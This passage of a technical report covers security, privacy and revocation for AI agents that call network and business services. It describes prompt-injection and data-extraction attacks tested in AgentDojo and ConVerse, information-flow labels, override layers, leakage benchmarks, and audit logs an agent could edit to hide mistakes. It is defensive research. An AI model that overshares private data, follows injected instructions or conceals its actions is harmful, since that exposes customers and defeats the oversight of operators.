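In all these designs, the functions behind the translator do not need to support MCP. This separation is useful because MCP changes faster than 3GPP standards. MCP had three versions between June 2025 and July 2026, whereas Kheirkhah gives the usual interval between 3GPP releases as 18 months. If the NEF standard specified a particular version of MCP, that version would probably be out of date before operators installed it. Translating in the application function, or in a new function that the operator can update separately, avoids this problem.

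How the agent finds the tools depends on whether it is a trusted application. An untrusted application gets a list from the operator or searches through CAPIF. A trusted one may also search the NRF if the operator allows it, but this exposes more of the core's internal structure, and the uplink doesn't require it.

### A fixed-rule check between plan and action

Translating an intent becomes riskier if the network uses a language model to do it. The model might turn a request for "a steady picture" into top priority for the whole cell. 3GPP is considering two ways to put AI into the core, and ABI Research's *AI in 6G* describes how they advanced at a meeting in May 2026.

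China Mobile, Huawei, ZTE and others propose adding agent functions inside the core network that would use the existing functions as tools. Nokia, Ericsson, AT&T and others want a separate AI domain, connected to the core through a translator, so that the existing functions stay predictable and free of AI. SK Telecom supports both. The participants agreed that every AI-driven action must pass through a layer that the operator controls and can use to override the AI or switch it off.

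Shuang and Menghan, who work for ZTE and China Telecom, describe such a layer in the first design. With the uplink order, it would work roughly like this:

1. An access function checks that the repair company's agent may send the request.
2. A planning agent breaks the intent into steps, such as finding line 117's connection and raising its upload priority.
3. A governance function audits the plan and turns the approved steps into standard network requests, using fixed rules instead of a model.
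4. A bridging function checks each request again and passes it to the ordinary network functions.
5. The governance function monitors the network's condition while the plan runs.

If the planning agent proposes to reserve all 200 lines, the governance function can check the proposal against the permission and refuse it, however persuasive the agent's explanation. This check works only for limits that somebody has written as rules.

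In the separate-domain design, an outside agent also enters through a single controlled point, and the translator sends only defined requests to the core. Ordinary calls could continue if the operator switched the AI domain off. This design seems the safer starting point, though the other may adapt better to unusual requests. Both are still proposals, and neither ABI Research nor Shuang and Menghan report tests of how many harmful plans such a check would stop, how many good ones it would refuse, or how much delay it would add.

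### Trust, quotas and crowded cells

Treating trusted and untrusted applications separately protects the core against unknown callers but helps less against prompt injection. If the operator trusted the repair company's agent and let it bypass the gateway, injected text could reach the core with one less check. Trusting a company doesn't make its model's output trustworthy. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* recommends the zero-trust approach, which means verifying every attempt to use something valuable and assuming that a break-in may already have happened. Under this approach, a trusted agent should still go through the gateway for anything that affects other customers.

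CAPIF already lets an operator set quotas for each caller: a total number of calls, a maximum number per second, and the hours during which it may call. The repair company's agent could be allowed three calls between 13:00 and 14:30, enough for the order, one retry and a cancellation. But one large request could reserve far more capacity than fifty small ones, so the operator also needs a limit on capacity.

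Suppose a cell can set aside 60 Mbit/s of upload capacity and each camera needs 8:

```
7 cameras × 8 Mbit/s = 56 Mbit/s   (fits)
8 cameras × 8 Mbit/s = 64 Mbit/s   (too much)
```

The base station has to refuse the eighth camera even if its agent has a valid token. The operator might limit each customer to three places, so that one company's agents can't take all seven and leave none for a competitor working in the same street. 5G also ranks reservations by priority, so a full base station can drop a low-ranking reservation to make room for a more important one, such as an emergency call.

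Refusing agents can add load, because they may retry. If 200 agents each retry once a second, the gateway receives 12,000 requests a minute. If each agent instead waits 1 second before its first retry and doubles the wait after each further refusal, the gateway receives 1,200 requests in the first minute. The gateway should enforce these waiting times instead of relying on agents to keep to them.

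Requests can conflict even when each program is acting within its permissions. For example, the repair company's agent may have reserved line 117 until 14:30, while the operator's energy-saving software schedules part of the cell's radio equipment to switch off at 14:10. The operator needs a function with access to both decisions and a rule, fixed in advance, about which takes priority. For a paid reservation, the rule should probably delay the switch-off by 20 minutes.

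### Security decisions and the timetable

A separate 3GPP group is studying 6G security in TR 33.801-01. Ericsson expects the group to cover AI systems and the interfaces that open the network to applications, and wants threat analysis to guide the design from the start.

The February draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) divides the work into seven areas, including security for outside access. It lists four specific issues, two about the overall security architecture and two about radio, and records no agreements on any of them. None of the four concerns AI agents, though the group may have added to the draft since then.

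At that stage, it was still undecided how a 6G network should authenticate an outside agent and what the gateway must check before it accepts an intent. The draft's area on outside access is meant to secure whatever mechanisms the architecture study defines, so the security group cannot finish this part until the architects have chosen, even though the design is supposed to include security from the start.

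Kheirkhah gives these dates:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The architecture study and the binding service requirements are complete |
| March to June 2028 | The architecture specification goes from at least 80% complete to finished |
| December 2028 | The detailed protocols are finished |
| March 2029 | The machine-readable interface definitions are final |
| From 2030 | The first commercial 6G networks open |

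The dates for 2028 and 2029 come from a proposal that had broad support in March 2026, although some participants thought the final step was too rushed. Work on protocols for AI began in the second quarter of 2026. By July, according to Shuang and Menghan, it had covered only two design considerations.

ABI Research expects 3GPP to specify both designs for AI in the core and let each operator choose. It adds that no 3GPP deadline forces a decision between agent protocols such as MCP and A2A, and advises operators to demand compatibility from their suppliers now. The repair company will have to order its uplinks through 5G interfaces for at least three more years. It should keep its limits on lines, times and spending in its own code so it can reuse them with whatever 6G interface the operator chooses.

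## Limiting what agents disclose to services and to each other

The repair company's agent may read the customer's record because it needs the address and time of the job. It may also contact the footage analyst. Neither permission determines whether it may share the record with the analyst. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the same gap for an agent that deploys software. Access control lets the agent read a secret key because it has a good reason to, but the agent should send the key only to the deployment server.

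For the two requests in the example, the company could start by listing what each recipient needs:

| Information | Mobile operator | Footage analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Camera line, start and end time | Needs them | Doesn't need them |
| Footage | Carries it, but has no need to view it | Needs it, without sound or location data |
| Kind of damage to look for | Doesn't need it | Needs it |
| Price limit for the uplink | Needs it only to enforce it | Doesn't need it |
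| Customer's name and address | Doesn't need them | Doesn't need them |
| Customer's payment details | Doesn't need them | Doesn't need them |

The last two rows are easy to agree on but harder to put into practice, because the footage may show an envelope with the customer's name on it. Disclosing the price limit carries a less obvious risk, which is that an operator that sets prices case by case could charge the full 5 euros once it sees the agent will pay that much.

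### Judging a disclosure by its setting

The table is based on contextual integrity, a view of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things to look at: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A customer who lets the repair company film a leaking bathroom probably expects a damage specialist to see the video. Sending that video to the customer's insurer breaks the norm, even though the sender and the content are the same.

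*Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a violation as breaking the norms of the context, not merely sending sensitive text. A list of secret words therefore can't define a leak. For example, it is useful to tell a technician that nobody is home until 14:30 but dangerous to tell a stranger, and no ordinary filter would classify that fact as sensitive.

People also disagree about the norms. To get an agreed set of private facts for the test in *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each fact from three points of view: a person who guards privacy strictly, one who accepts disclosure when a task requires it, and one who is mostly unconcerned. They kept a fact only if all three objected to sharing it. This makes the test fair but leaves out the disputed cases, where a company most needs a rule.

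### Less in tokens and credentials

Many access tokens are signed but not encrypted, so every service that receives one can read it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible into tokens, and using opaque tokens where limiting disclosure matters most. When a service looks up an opaque token with the authorisation server, the server can limit its reply to the facts that service needs, but it also learns when and where the agent uses the token. Kasselman and colleagues also want services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token.

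Sometimes the agent has to prove one fact from a credential that contains several. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends selective disclosure using the SD-JWT format. For example, if a trade body has certified five facts about the repair company and the analyst only wants to know whether the company is a licensed installer, the agent can disclose that fact without the other four.

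1. The trade body combines each fact with its own random value, called a salt, and hashes the result.
2. It signs the list of five digests and gives the company the list, the facts and the salts.
3. The agent sends the analyst the signed list, the one fact and that fact's salt.
4. The analyst repeats the hash and looks for the result in the signed list:

```
H( salt, "licensed installer", "yes" )
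```

Without the salts, the analyst could hash every plausible licence number and see which one matched a hidden digest. But the signed list is the same each time, so two analysts who compare their copies can tell that they dealt with the same company. To prevent this, the company needs a separate copy of the credential, with fresh salts, for each recipient. Selective disclosure also works only for facts in fixed fields, so it does not limit what an agent writes in its own words.

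### Less in front of the model

Withholding data from a model prevents the model from disclosing it. Staab and colleagues describe AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that restricts an agent to the data its task requires before the agent talks to outsiders. For the footage order, ordinary code could give the model the clip and the kind of damage to look for, and leave out the rest of the customer's record. Restricting data this way is probably the best first step for any job that follows a fixed form.

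Software that either shows or hides data works less well when the agent has to search through ordinary documents. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of an email between two people buying a house, which contains the number of bedrooms they want, both their salaries and the date of a fertility appointment. An estate agent needs to know the number of bedrooms. If the software withholds the email, the assistant can't find that number, but if it passes the email on, the model also sees the salaries and the appointment. Often the recipient also needs a fact in a less exact form, such as a price range instead of two salaries, which showing or hiding the email can't provide.

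### Filters between the agents

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the user's data and another on incoming messages. The data filter makes facts less specific before the assistant sees them. It changes a home address to "departing from the Paris area", and reduces a list of medicines to a food allergy if the task only concerns meals.

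The message filter converts whatever the outside agent writes into a fixed set of fields. A language model fills in the fields, and ordinary code then checks every value and discards anything that doesn't fit. For the footage analyst, the fields might be:

```
damage_found:  yes | no
damage_type:   water | mould | crack
severity:      1 to 5
clip_time:     minutes and seconds
```

This limits what the two agents can discuss. If the analyst's agent asks for the customer's phone number "to confirm the findings", no field can hold the request, so the repair company's model never reads it. The assistant receives placeholders like "hotel_1" instead of names that can't be listed in advance, such as hotel names.

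On ConVerse, which contains 864 attacks, the two filters together reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84% to 10%, and GPT-5 did its tasks about as well as before or better. Two of the people who developed the filters also built ConVerse. The filters learned their rules from sample conversations in the same domains as the test, so they would probably do worse on an unfamiliar kind of job. Fixed fields also exclude useful information that nobody anticipated. If the analyst notices bare wiring next to the leak, the fields above have no place for it, so the company would want an "other" value that sends the original report to an employee.

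Restricting the purpose for which data is used is harder than restricting its subject. PrivacyFlow, the planner that Staab and colleagues built, records why each item was collected and compares that with the planned use before the agent sends it. But once the footage has been sent, the repair company has no technical way to prevent the analyst from training a model on it. It can attach terms to the order, such as deletion after 24 hours, but it relies on the analyst to keep them and on a contract or the law if the analyst does not.

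### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything a program makes from that data, and checks the label before the result goes anywhere. Operating systems and web browsers used it long before agents did. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a system called FIDES.

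FIDES keeps two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether the data came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. In the example:

```
footage                        readers: company, analyst   trusted
customer record                readers: company            trusted
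analyst's report               readers: company, analyst   untrusted

text from footage and record   readers: company            trusted
text from footage and report   readers: company, analyst   untrusted
```

Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced that action. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The agent could send the analyst the clip, but not a note that the model wrote after reading both the clip and the customer's record.

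With these rules alone, an agent that read the analyst's report could take no consequential action for the rest of the job. FIDES gets round this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work:

1. When the report arrives, the agent's code stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model can have the report filed in the job folder without reading it, by passing on the name.
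3. If it has to know whether the analyst found damage, it puts the question to a second model, which has no tools and must answer yes or no.
4. The planning model reads that answer. Text hidden in the report could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no has no room for a new instruction.
5. The planning model may also open the whole report. From then on its context counts as untrusted, and the code blocks consequential actions.

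CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates a planning model from a model that reads untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive during the task, whereas FIDES lets the planner look at a result and accept tighter limits afterwards. CaMeL can also restrict where each piece of data goes, but only if somebody writes the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without them, CaMeL keeps the two models apart but doesn't check data flows. A company that installed CaMeL without writing policies would have some protection against hijacking but none against disclosure.

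### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in which attackers can plant instructions. With GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attacks. An agent using FIDES carried out 21 with the policy checks off and none with them on. The test was easier than real use, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the attacks used. A company has to guess where attacks will come from and may miss a field.

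The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. A stronger model, o1, did better. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less performance.

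Kolluri and colleagues think the first row is a misleading baseline, because in practice an agent without such checks must ask a person before every consequential action. They counted only the tasks that an agent finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies in advance. On this measure, labels reduce how often agents need approval, which is valuable when people tend to approve almost everything.

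Microsoft now offers FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next.

In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of the two rules, which weakens privacy protection. If no untrusted text influenced the agent, it may send a customer's record to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended this. That assumption is reasonable when the concern is prompt injection but fails when the model overshares by itself, so the repair company should always require the rule about readers for customer data.

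### Paraphrase, inference and spreading labels

A filter that looks for the customer's name will pass "the dentist on Market Street". Labels handle this better, because whatever the model writes after reading the record inherits the record's label, however the model words it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes use of this. Its code keeps track of the records an agent has read and gives them to a checker together with the outgoing text, so that the checker can look for paraphrases and coded references. (The paper also claims that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. Costa and colleagues describe a check in ordinary code, with the model deciding only what to open.)

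Inference is harder to stop because what a recipient can deduce depends on what they already know, and a filter seldom has that information. In a pilot by Staab and colleagues, an agent sent a manager a meeting agenda that mentioned procedure deviations and "remediation actions". The agenda didn't mention the confidential audit of that manager, but the manager could work it out.

An agent's actions can also reveal information. If the repair agent extends the uplink whenever the analyst finds damage, the operator can infer the finding from the extension, even though nobody sent it. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because it would forbid nearly every externally visible action once an agent had read something secret.

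Labels also spread, because a model mixes everything in its context and the system has to assume that each output draws on all of it. Once the model has read the customer's record, even "please check the ceiling" is labelled as readable only by the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and adds that agents sometimes have good reason to release selected sensitive information, which conservative rules prevent. It suggests labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains. Until such labels work, the practical answer is to start a new session for the footage order, without the customer's record.

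### How much agents leak in tests

Early tests looked at one agent doing one task. *AgentDAM* (2025), for example, checks whether web agents use or reveal private information that a task doesn't require. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests groups of agents in 200 negotiations where private facts are part of the task. An agent that reveals nothing may fail to reach a deal, so it has to decide how much to disclose.

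Four later tests give a better idea of the rates. In ConVerse, an assistant plans a trip, an insurance package or a house purchase with an outside agent that tries to extract private facts through plausible requests. For example, the outside agent asks about a couple's retirement plans, supposedly to find homes that suit "an active lifestyle". The other three tests have no attacker. Guo and colleagues gave agents office tasks across 11 applications. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, in which an agent works through a series of about six tasks while new emails and appointments arrive. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk, each with a long list of facts about its own user.

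| Test | Size | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomaa and colleagues | 611 privacy attacks, 7 models | Attacks that succeeded | 37% to 88% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks, 12 agents | Tasks with at least one leak | 32.5% to 94.4% |
| Staab and colleagues | 986 series of tasks, 6 models | Series with at least one leak | 47.1% to 87.0% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4,410 conversation set-ups, 7 models | Share of the off-limits facts that leaked | Roughly 1% to 5% |

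The user profiles contain 147 facts on average. If 100 of those are off limits, the 4% rate in the last row still means four leaked facts in one conversation.

The figures from Guo and colleagues are probably well above everyday rates, because they wrote instructions that tempt an agent to include too much, such as a request for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Their comparisons are more useful than the totals. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and on 43.6% in OpenClaw, so the software around a model affects leakage as well as the model. Agents gave away 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The repair company's agent would therefore probably withhold the customer's card number but might well mention that the customer is away until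 Friday.

In PrivacyBench, small rates add up. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got through 89.5% of single tasks without a leak. If leaks were independent of one another, the chance of getting through six tasks would be:

```
0.895^6 = 0.51
```

The measured leak rate was 52.9%. At that rate, an agent that handles thirty tasks a day would almost certainly leak something every day. Its owner might not notice, because 86% to 92% of the leaks happened on tasks that the agent completed successfully.

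Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the worst of the twelve agents that Guo and colleagues tested, leaking on 94.4% of tasks. The two tests used different tasks and competitors, and Gemini models wrote and judged PrivacyBench, which may have favoured another Gemini model. Either way, one leakage ranking isn't enough for a company to choose a model by.

Some models leaked more in longer conversations. In the test by Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, the leak rate for one small reasoning model rose from about 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Models that passed on more of what the task needed generally leaked more. All seven models tested were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models. However, Gomaa and colleagues saw something similar in the leading models of 2025.

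### Asking the model to be careful

The easiest defence to add is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to protect private information, but a company can't rely on it. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues found that such a line cut leakage by about 61% on average, with almost no loss of useful content. Telling the agents to complete the task as fully as possible raised leakage by 39%. In a test by Staab and colleagues, a privacy instruction changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points and made one of three models worse.

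PrivacyFlow goes further and has the model plan its disclosures before it acts. The planner lists each item it would send, works out what information the recipient already has and could deduce, and then removes items or makes them vaguer. This reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. It also lowered the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.97 to 0.94 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.90 to 0.72 with DeepSeek V3.2. Runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long.

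The planner can ask the user when it is unsure, but GPT-5.4 did so on 89.4% of tasks, more often than most users would tolerate. No code enforces the plan, so the model can still depart from it when carrying it out. A company could have such a planner propose who may read each item and use label checks to enforce those choices. This would address a weakness of each method, but the checks would also enforce the planner's mistakes.

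### What the agent's identifier gives away

An agent that keeps its messages to the minimum can still reveal a good deal through its identifier. AIMS requires an agent to have a single stable identifier. If an individual's assistant presents that identifier to a pharmacy, a job site and a letting agency, the three can match their records.

Flanagan argues that such records would reveal more than web browsing does. A list of airline sites suggests that somebody is planning a trip, but an agent's request may also show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and allows for a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

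The repair company faces less risk, since its agent's identifier names the company, which the operator already knows. That changes if the company gives each technician a separate agent, because the operator could then follow each technician's working day through the orders.

One reply is to do for the agent what Hardt's draft does for the person, and use a different identifier at each service. SpruceID calls these pairwise identifiers, and the company can derive them from a secret key:

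```
identifier = HMAC( secret key, agent's name + service's domain )
```

Two services see unrelated identifiers for the same agent, while the company can recalculate either one when it has to trace an order. The agent also needs a separate key pair for each service, because a public key is also an identifier. A shared payment card, delivery address or network address can still link the records. Services can also no longer warn one another about a misbehaving agent by name.

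SpruceID also wants an agent's identity to include a chain of delegation back to a responsible person or organisation. If every service received that chain, separate identifiers would be pointless. The two are compatible only if the issuer keeps the chain and discloses it when there is a dispute, which requires trusting the issuer to do both.

If a service asks the issuer at every call whether an agent's credential is still valid, the issuer learns which services the agent uses. SpruceID recommends published status lists instead. The service downloads the status of many credentials at once, so the issuer can't tell which one the service is checking.

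One stable name is fine for the uplink, because the operator has to bill somebody. The repair company would do better to use a separate identifier with each analyst that the agent finds through a search, and to keep the list linking those identifiers in its own records. A private person would have to rely on the assistant's provider to do this, and the provider would then know every service the person uses.

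## Withdrawing access and keeping a record of what was done

If the repair company's agent uses a different identifier with each analyst, the company will need its list of those identifiers to cut the agent off. The company also has to decide what to withdraw, since an agent's access depends on several things that end separately.

### What can end and what carries on

| What somebody withdraws | Who can do it | What stops | What may keep working |
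|---|---|---|---|
| An access token | The authorisation server that issued it | Calls with that token, at services that check its status | The agent's ability to get another token |
| A delegation, such as an employee's approval | The employee or the authorisation server | New tokens based on that approval | Tokens already issued, and other approvals |
| The agent's credential | The repair company's issuer | New logins | Access tokens that the agent obtained earlier |
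| A registry record | The owner or the registry | New callers who look the agent up | Callers who saved the address, and every token |
| The agent itself | Whoever runs it | Anything that copy would have done next | Other copies, sub-agents, and keys or tokens that a thief copied |

Most of these gaps exist because a service can check a signed token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but the service will also accept a token that the server cancelled a minute ago.

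Withdrawing approval may also fail to stop every agent in a chain. The token exchange standard leaves it to each implementation whether cancelling a token also cancels the tokens exchanged for it, so the footage agent might still be able to write to storage after the repair company has withdrawn its approval.

The repair company should revoke the agent's credential first, then its approvals, then any access tokens that are still valid. If it starts with the tokens, a thief who holds the agent's key can get new ones. Revoking access does not undo earlier actions, so an uplink the agent has already booked stays booked until somebody cancels it.

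### Short lifetimes

The simplest method is to let access run out. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and the gain is easy to calculate. If a theft is equally likely at any moment of a token's life, the thief has on average half of that life left:

```
average time left to the thief = lifetime / 2
tokens issued per hour         = agents × 60 / lifetime in minutes

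60-minute tokens:  30 minutes     1,000 × 60 / 60 =  1,000
 5-minute tokens:  2.5 minutes    1,000 × 60 / 5  = 12,000
```

The second column is for 1,000 agents in constant use. Halving the time a thief can use a stolen token doubles the number of tokens the server must issue, but even 5-minute tokens require only 12,000 an hour, or about three a second, which is a small load for a server. The bigger drawback is that the agents depend on that server. If it fails for ten minutes, all 1,000 agents with 5-minute tokens lose access within the first five minutes, compared with about 167 over the full ten minutes if they have 60-minute tokens that expire at evenly spread times.

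The calculation assumes that the thief has only the access token. Many agents also hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who can use the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until somebody notices, so a 5-minute lifetime makes almost no difference. The same is true of a thief who controls the machine the agent runs on, because the agent will probably pass the issuer's checks and have its credential renewed.

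Tying the refresh token to the agent's private key helps if a thief can't reach the key. The server can also replace the refresh token at every use. If someone then reuses an old token, the server can detect that two parties hold copies and cancel both copies.

### Asking for the status or waiting for a signal

To detect a withdrawal sooner, a service can check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active, which is known in OAuth as introspection. This detects a withdrawal immediately but requires a query for every call. If each of the 1,000 agents makes ten calls a minute, that is 600,000 queries an hour. Services usually save the answer for a while to reduce the load, and during that time they can again miss a withdrawal.

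The third method is for whoever detects a problem to tell the services. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security messages to another that has subscribed to them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about changes during a session, such as the session ending or its risk level rising. A related profile, RISC, covers incidents affecting a whole account. The OpenID Foundation approved all three as final specifications in 2025.

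| Method | Longest delay before refusal | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | The token's full lifetime | More tokens, and dependence on the issuing server | The thief can renew |
| Status check | None, or as long as the service saves answers | A query per call | The authorisation server is down or doesn't know of the theft |
| Pushed signal | Usually seconds | Both sides must set up the connection beforehand | The service never subscribed, or ignores the message |

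In the AIMS draft, subscribing is optional, but once a service has received a warning, it must stop using the affected tokens and any decisions it has saved "without undue delay". Kasselman and colleagues set no deadline, so a contract between two companies should set one. They also list milder responses, such as reducing the agent's privileges or running the policy check again, which suit a warning that may be a false alarm.

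An analyst that the agent found through a search an hour ago will have no such connection to the repair company. In such cases, short-lived access may be the only protection.

### One warning, from detection to refusal

Suppose somebody has copied the repair agent's key, along with a token that allows its holder to read damage reports at the analysis company until 15:30. The two companies have a signal connection. With invented times, the withdrawal could go like this:

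1. At 14:40:00 the repair company's authorisation server gets a request signed with the agent's key from an address where the agent does not run. The server suspends the agent and tells the issuer to stop renewing its credential.
2. A second later the server signs a message and sends it to the analysis company:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.repair.example",
  "aud": "https://login.analysis.example",
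  "iat": 1796650801,
  "jti": "warning-0421",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "uri",
    "uri": "spiffe://repair.example/agent/field-video"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "event_timestamp": 1796650800
    }
  }
}
```

3. The analysis company checks the signature, the audience, and whether this sender may report on this agent. Without the last check, any customer could cut off a competitor's agents. It then acknowledges the message.
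4. Its authorisation server cancels the agent's refresh tokens. The report service deletes its saved decisions and blocks the agent's name until 15:30, when the last outstanding token expires.
5. At 14:40:10 the thief asks for a report. The token has a valid signature and almost 50 minutes left, but the service finds the name on its list, answers with status code 401 and logs the refusal with the number of the warning.

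The acknowledgement in step 3 confirms only that the message arrived. If step 4 fails, the repair company will believe the agent is locked out when it isn't, so the two companies should rehearse the procedure with a test agent.

Blocking the name also stops the genuine agent. If the service instead refuses only tokens issued before the warning, the genuine agent can return as soon as it has a new key.

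### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers used access delegated to Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, to steal data from Salesforce accounts on a large scale. Drift turned conversations on companies' websites into leads in Salesforce, where those companies keep their customer records, so it held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports where the attack began, and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, describes the theft.

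| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account, download code and explore its systems. They later enter Drift's cloud environment and take customers' tokens |
| 8 August | The earliest known theft of Salesforce data |
| 9 August | Attackers read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| 18 August | The last known theft of Salesforce data |
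| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google publishes its warning |
| 28 August | Google says that every token connected to Drift may be compromised, and revokes those for email |

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. They included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had still not explained in September how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

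The revocation on 20 August ended only one kind of access. The email tokens remained valid until 28 August, 19 days after their first known misuse. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also held tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and many other services. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, so customers had little reason to check their other connections.

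Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have prevented little. With 5-minute tokens, a thief with a working refresh token would have had to renew access 3,456 times between 8 and 20 August, which a script could easily do. Better monitoring might have helped more. The attackers counted the records of each type and then exported them in bulk, which is unusual for a chatbot that enters leads. Some of their requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and one of their programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". But Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, says attackers who stay within the access a user already has often go undetected.

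The theft matters for agents because an agent platform, like Drift, holds tokens for many customers and services in one place. The theft did not depend on any mistake by Drift's language model.

In October 2026, WorkOS had nothing to revoke because the AI security agent that copied its sales records had no credential of its own.

### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct the uplink order weeks later, somebody would need the following:

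| Record | Entry for the uplink | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `spiffe://repair.example/agent/field-video` | Which program made the call? |
| Principal | Employee 4821 | For whom? |
| Chain of delegation | Employee 4821, then the repair agent | Who passed on the authority? |
| Permission | One booking, line 117, 14:00 to 14:30, at most 5 euros | What was the agent allowed to do? |
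| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the operator's rules | Was the decision right under the rules of that day? |
| Request | Digest of the signed order, sent at 13:30 | What did the agent ask for? |
| Result | Reservation 88213, price 4.20 euros | What happened? |

Each entry also needs an exact time and a job number that the other companies' logs share.

The AIMS draft's minimum list covers much of this, and adds the risk level behind a decision and the cause of any revocation. It omits the result and the full chain, although the draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain. The result is worth adding because, if the base station had no capacity left, a log without it would show that the order was approved but not that the customer never got the uplink.

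*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides audit records into four kinds. Interaction records hold what the user asked for or approved, and action records hold calls to services. Delegation records hold the authority that one party passed to another. Authorisation transition records hold every change in what the agent may do, including revocation and expiry. By reading these transition records in sequence, an auditor can work out what the agent was permitted to do at any moment, provided the companies' clocks agree. In the theft above, a report request at 14:39 was permitted, but one at 14:41 was not.

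The user's system, the agent and the service each keep their own records. The service logs the request it received, not the agent's account of it, so an auditor can compare the service's record with the agent's.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

If an agent can edit its own log, it can hide its mistakes, and an attacker who controls it can hide what they did. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want a separate party to store the records. In the Drift case, the attackers deleted their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found that this left the logs intact, so customers could still check which data had been taken.

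The records can also go into a transparency log, which exposes later changes. A signed report from the machine can give some evidence of which software produced the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

A log full of working tokens would also be an obvious target for theft. The Drift attackers, for example, searched the data they had copied for passwords and cloud keys. The AIMS draft recommends logging a token's digest instead, which is enough to match the token to its log entries but can't be used to log in.

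Digests of guessable personal data, such as phone numbers, also need a secret salt, as in selective disclosure. If the log holds only such digests and the company keeps the contents elsewhere, it can later delete a customer's details without invalidating the log.

An entry still reveals that an interaction took place and when. A job number shared between companies lets them link their records, and a full chain shows each company who else took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a job passes from one organisation to another.

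### The AUDIT proposal

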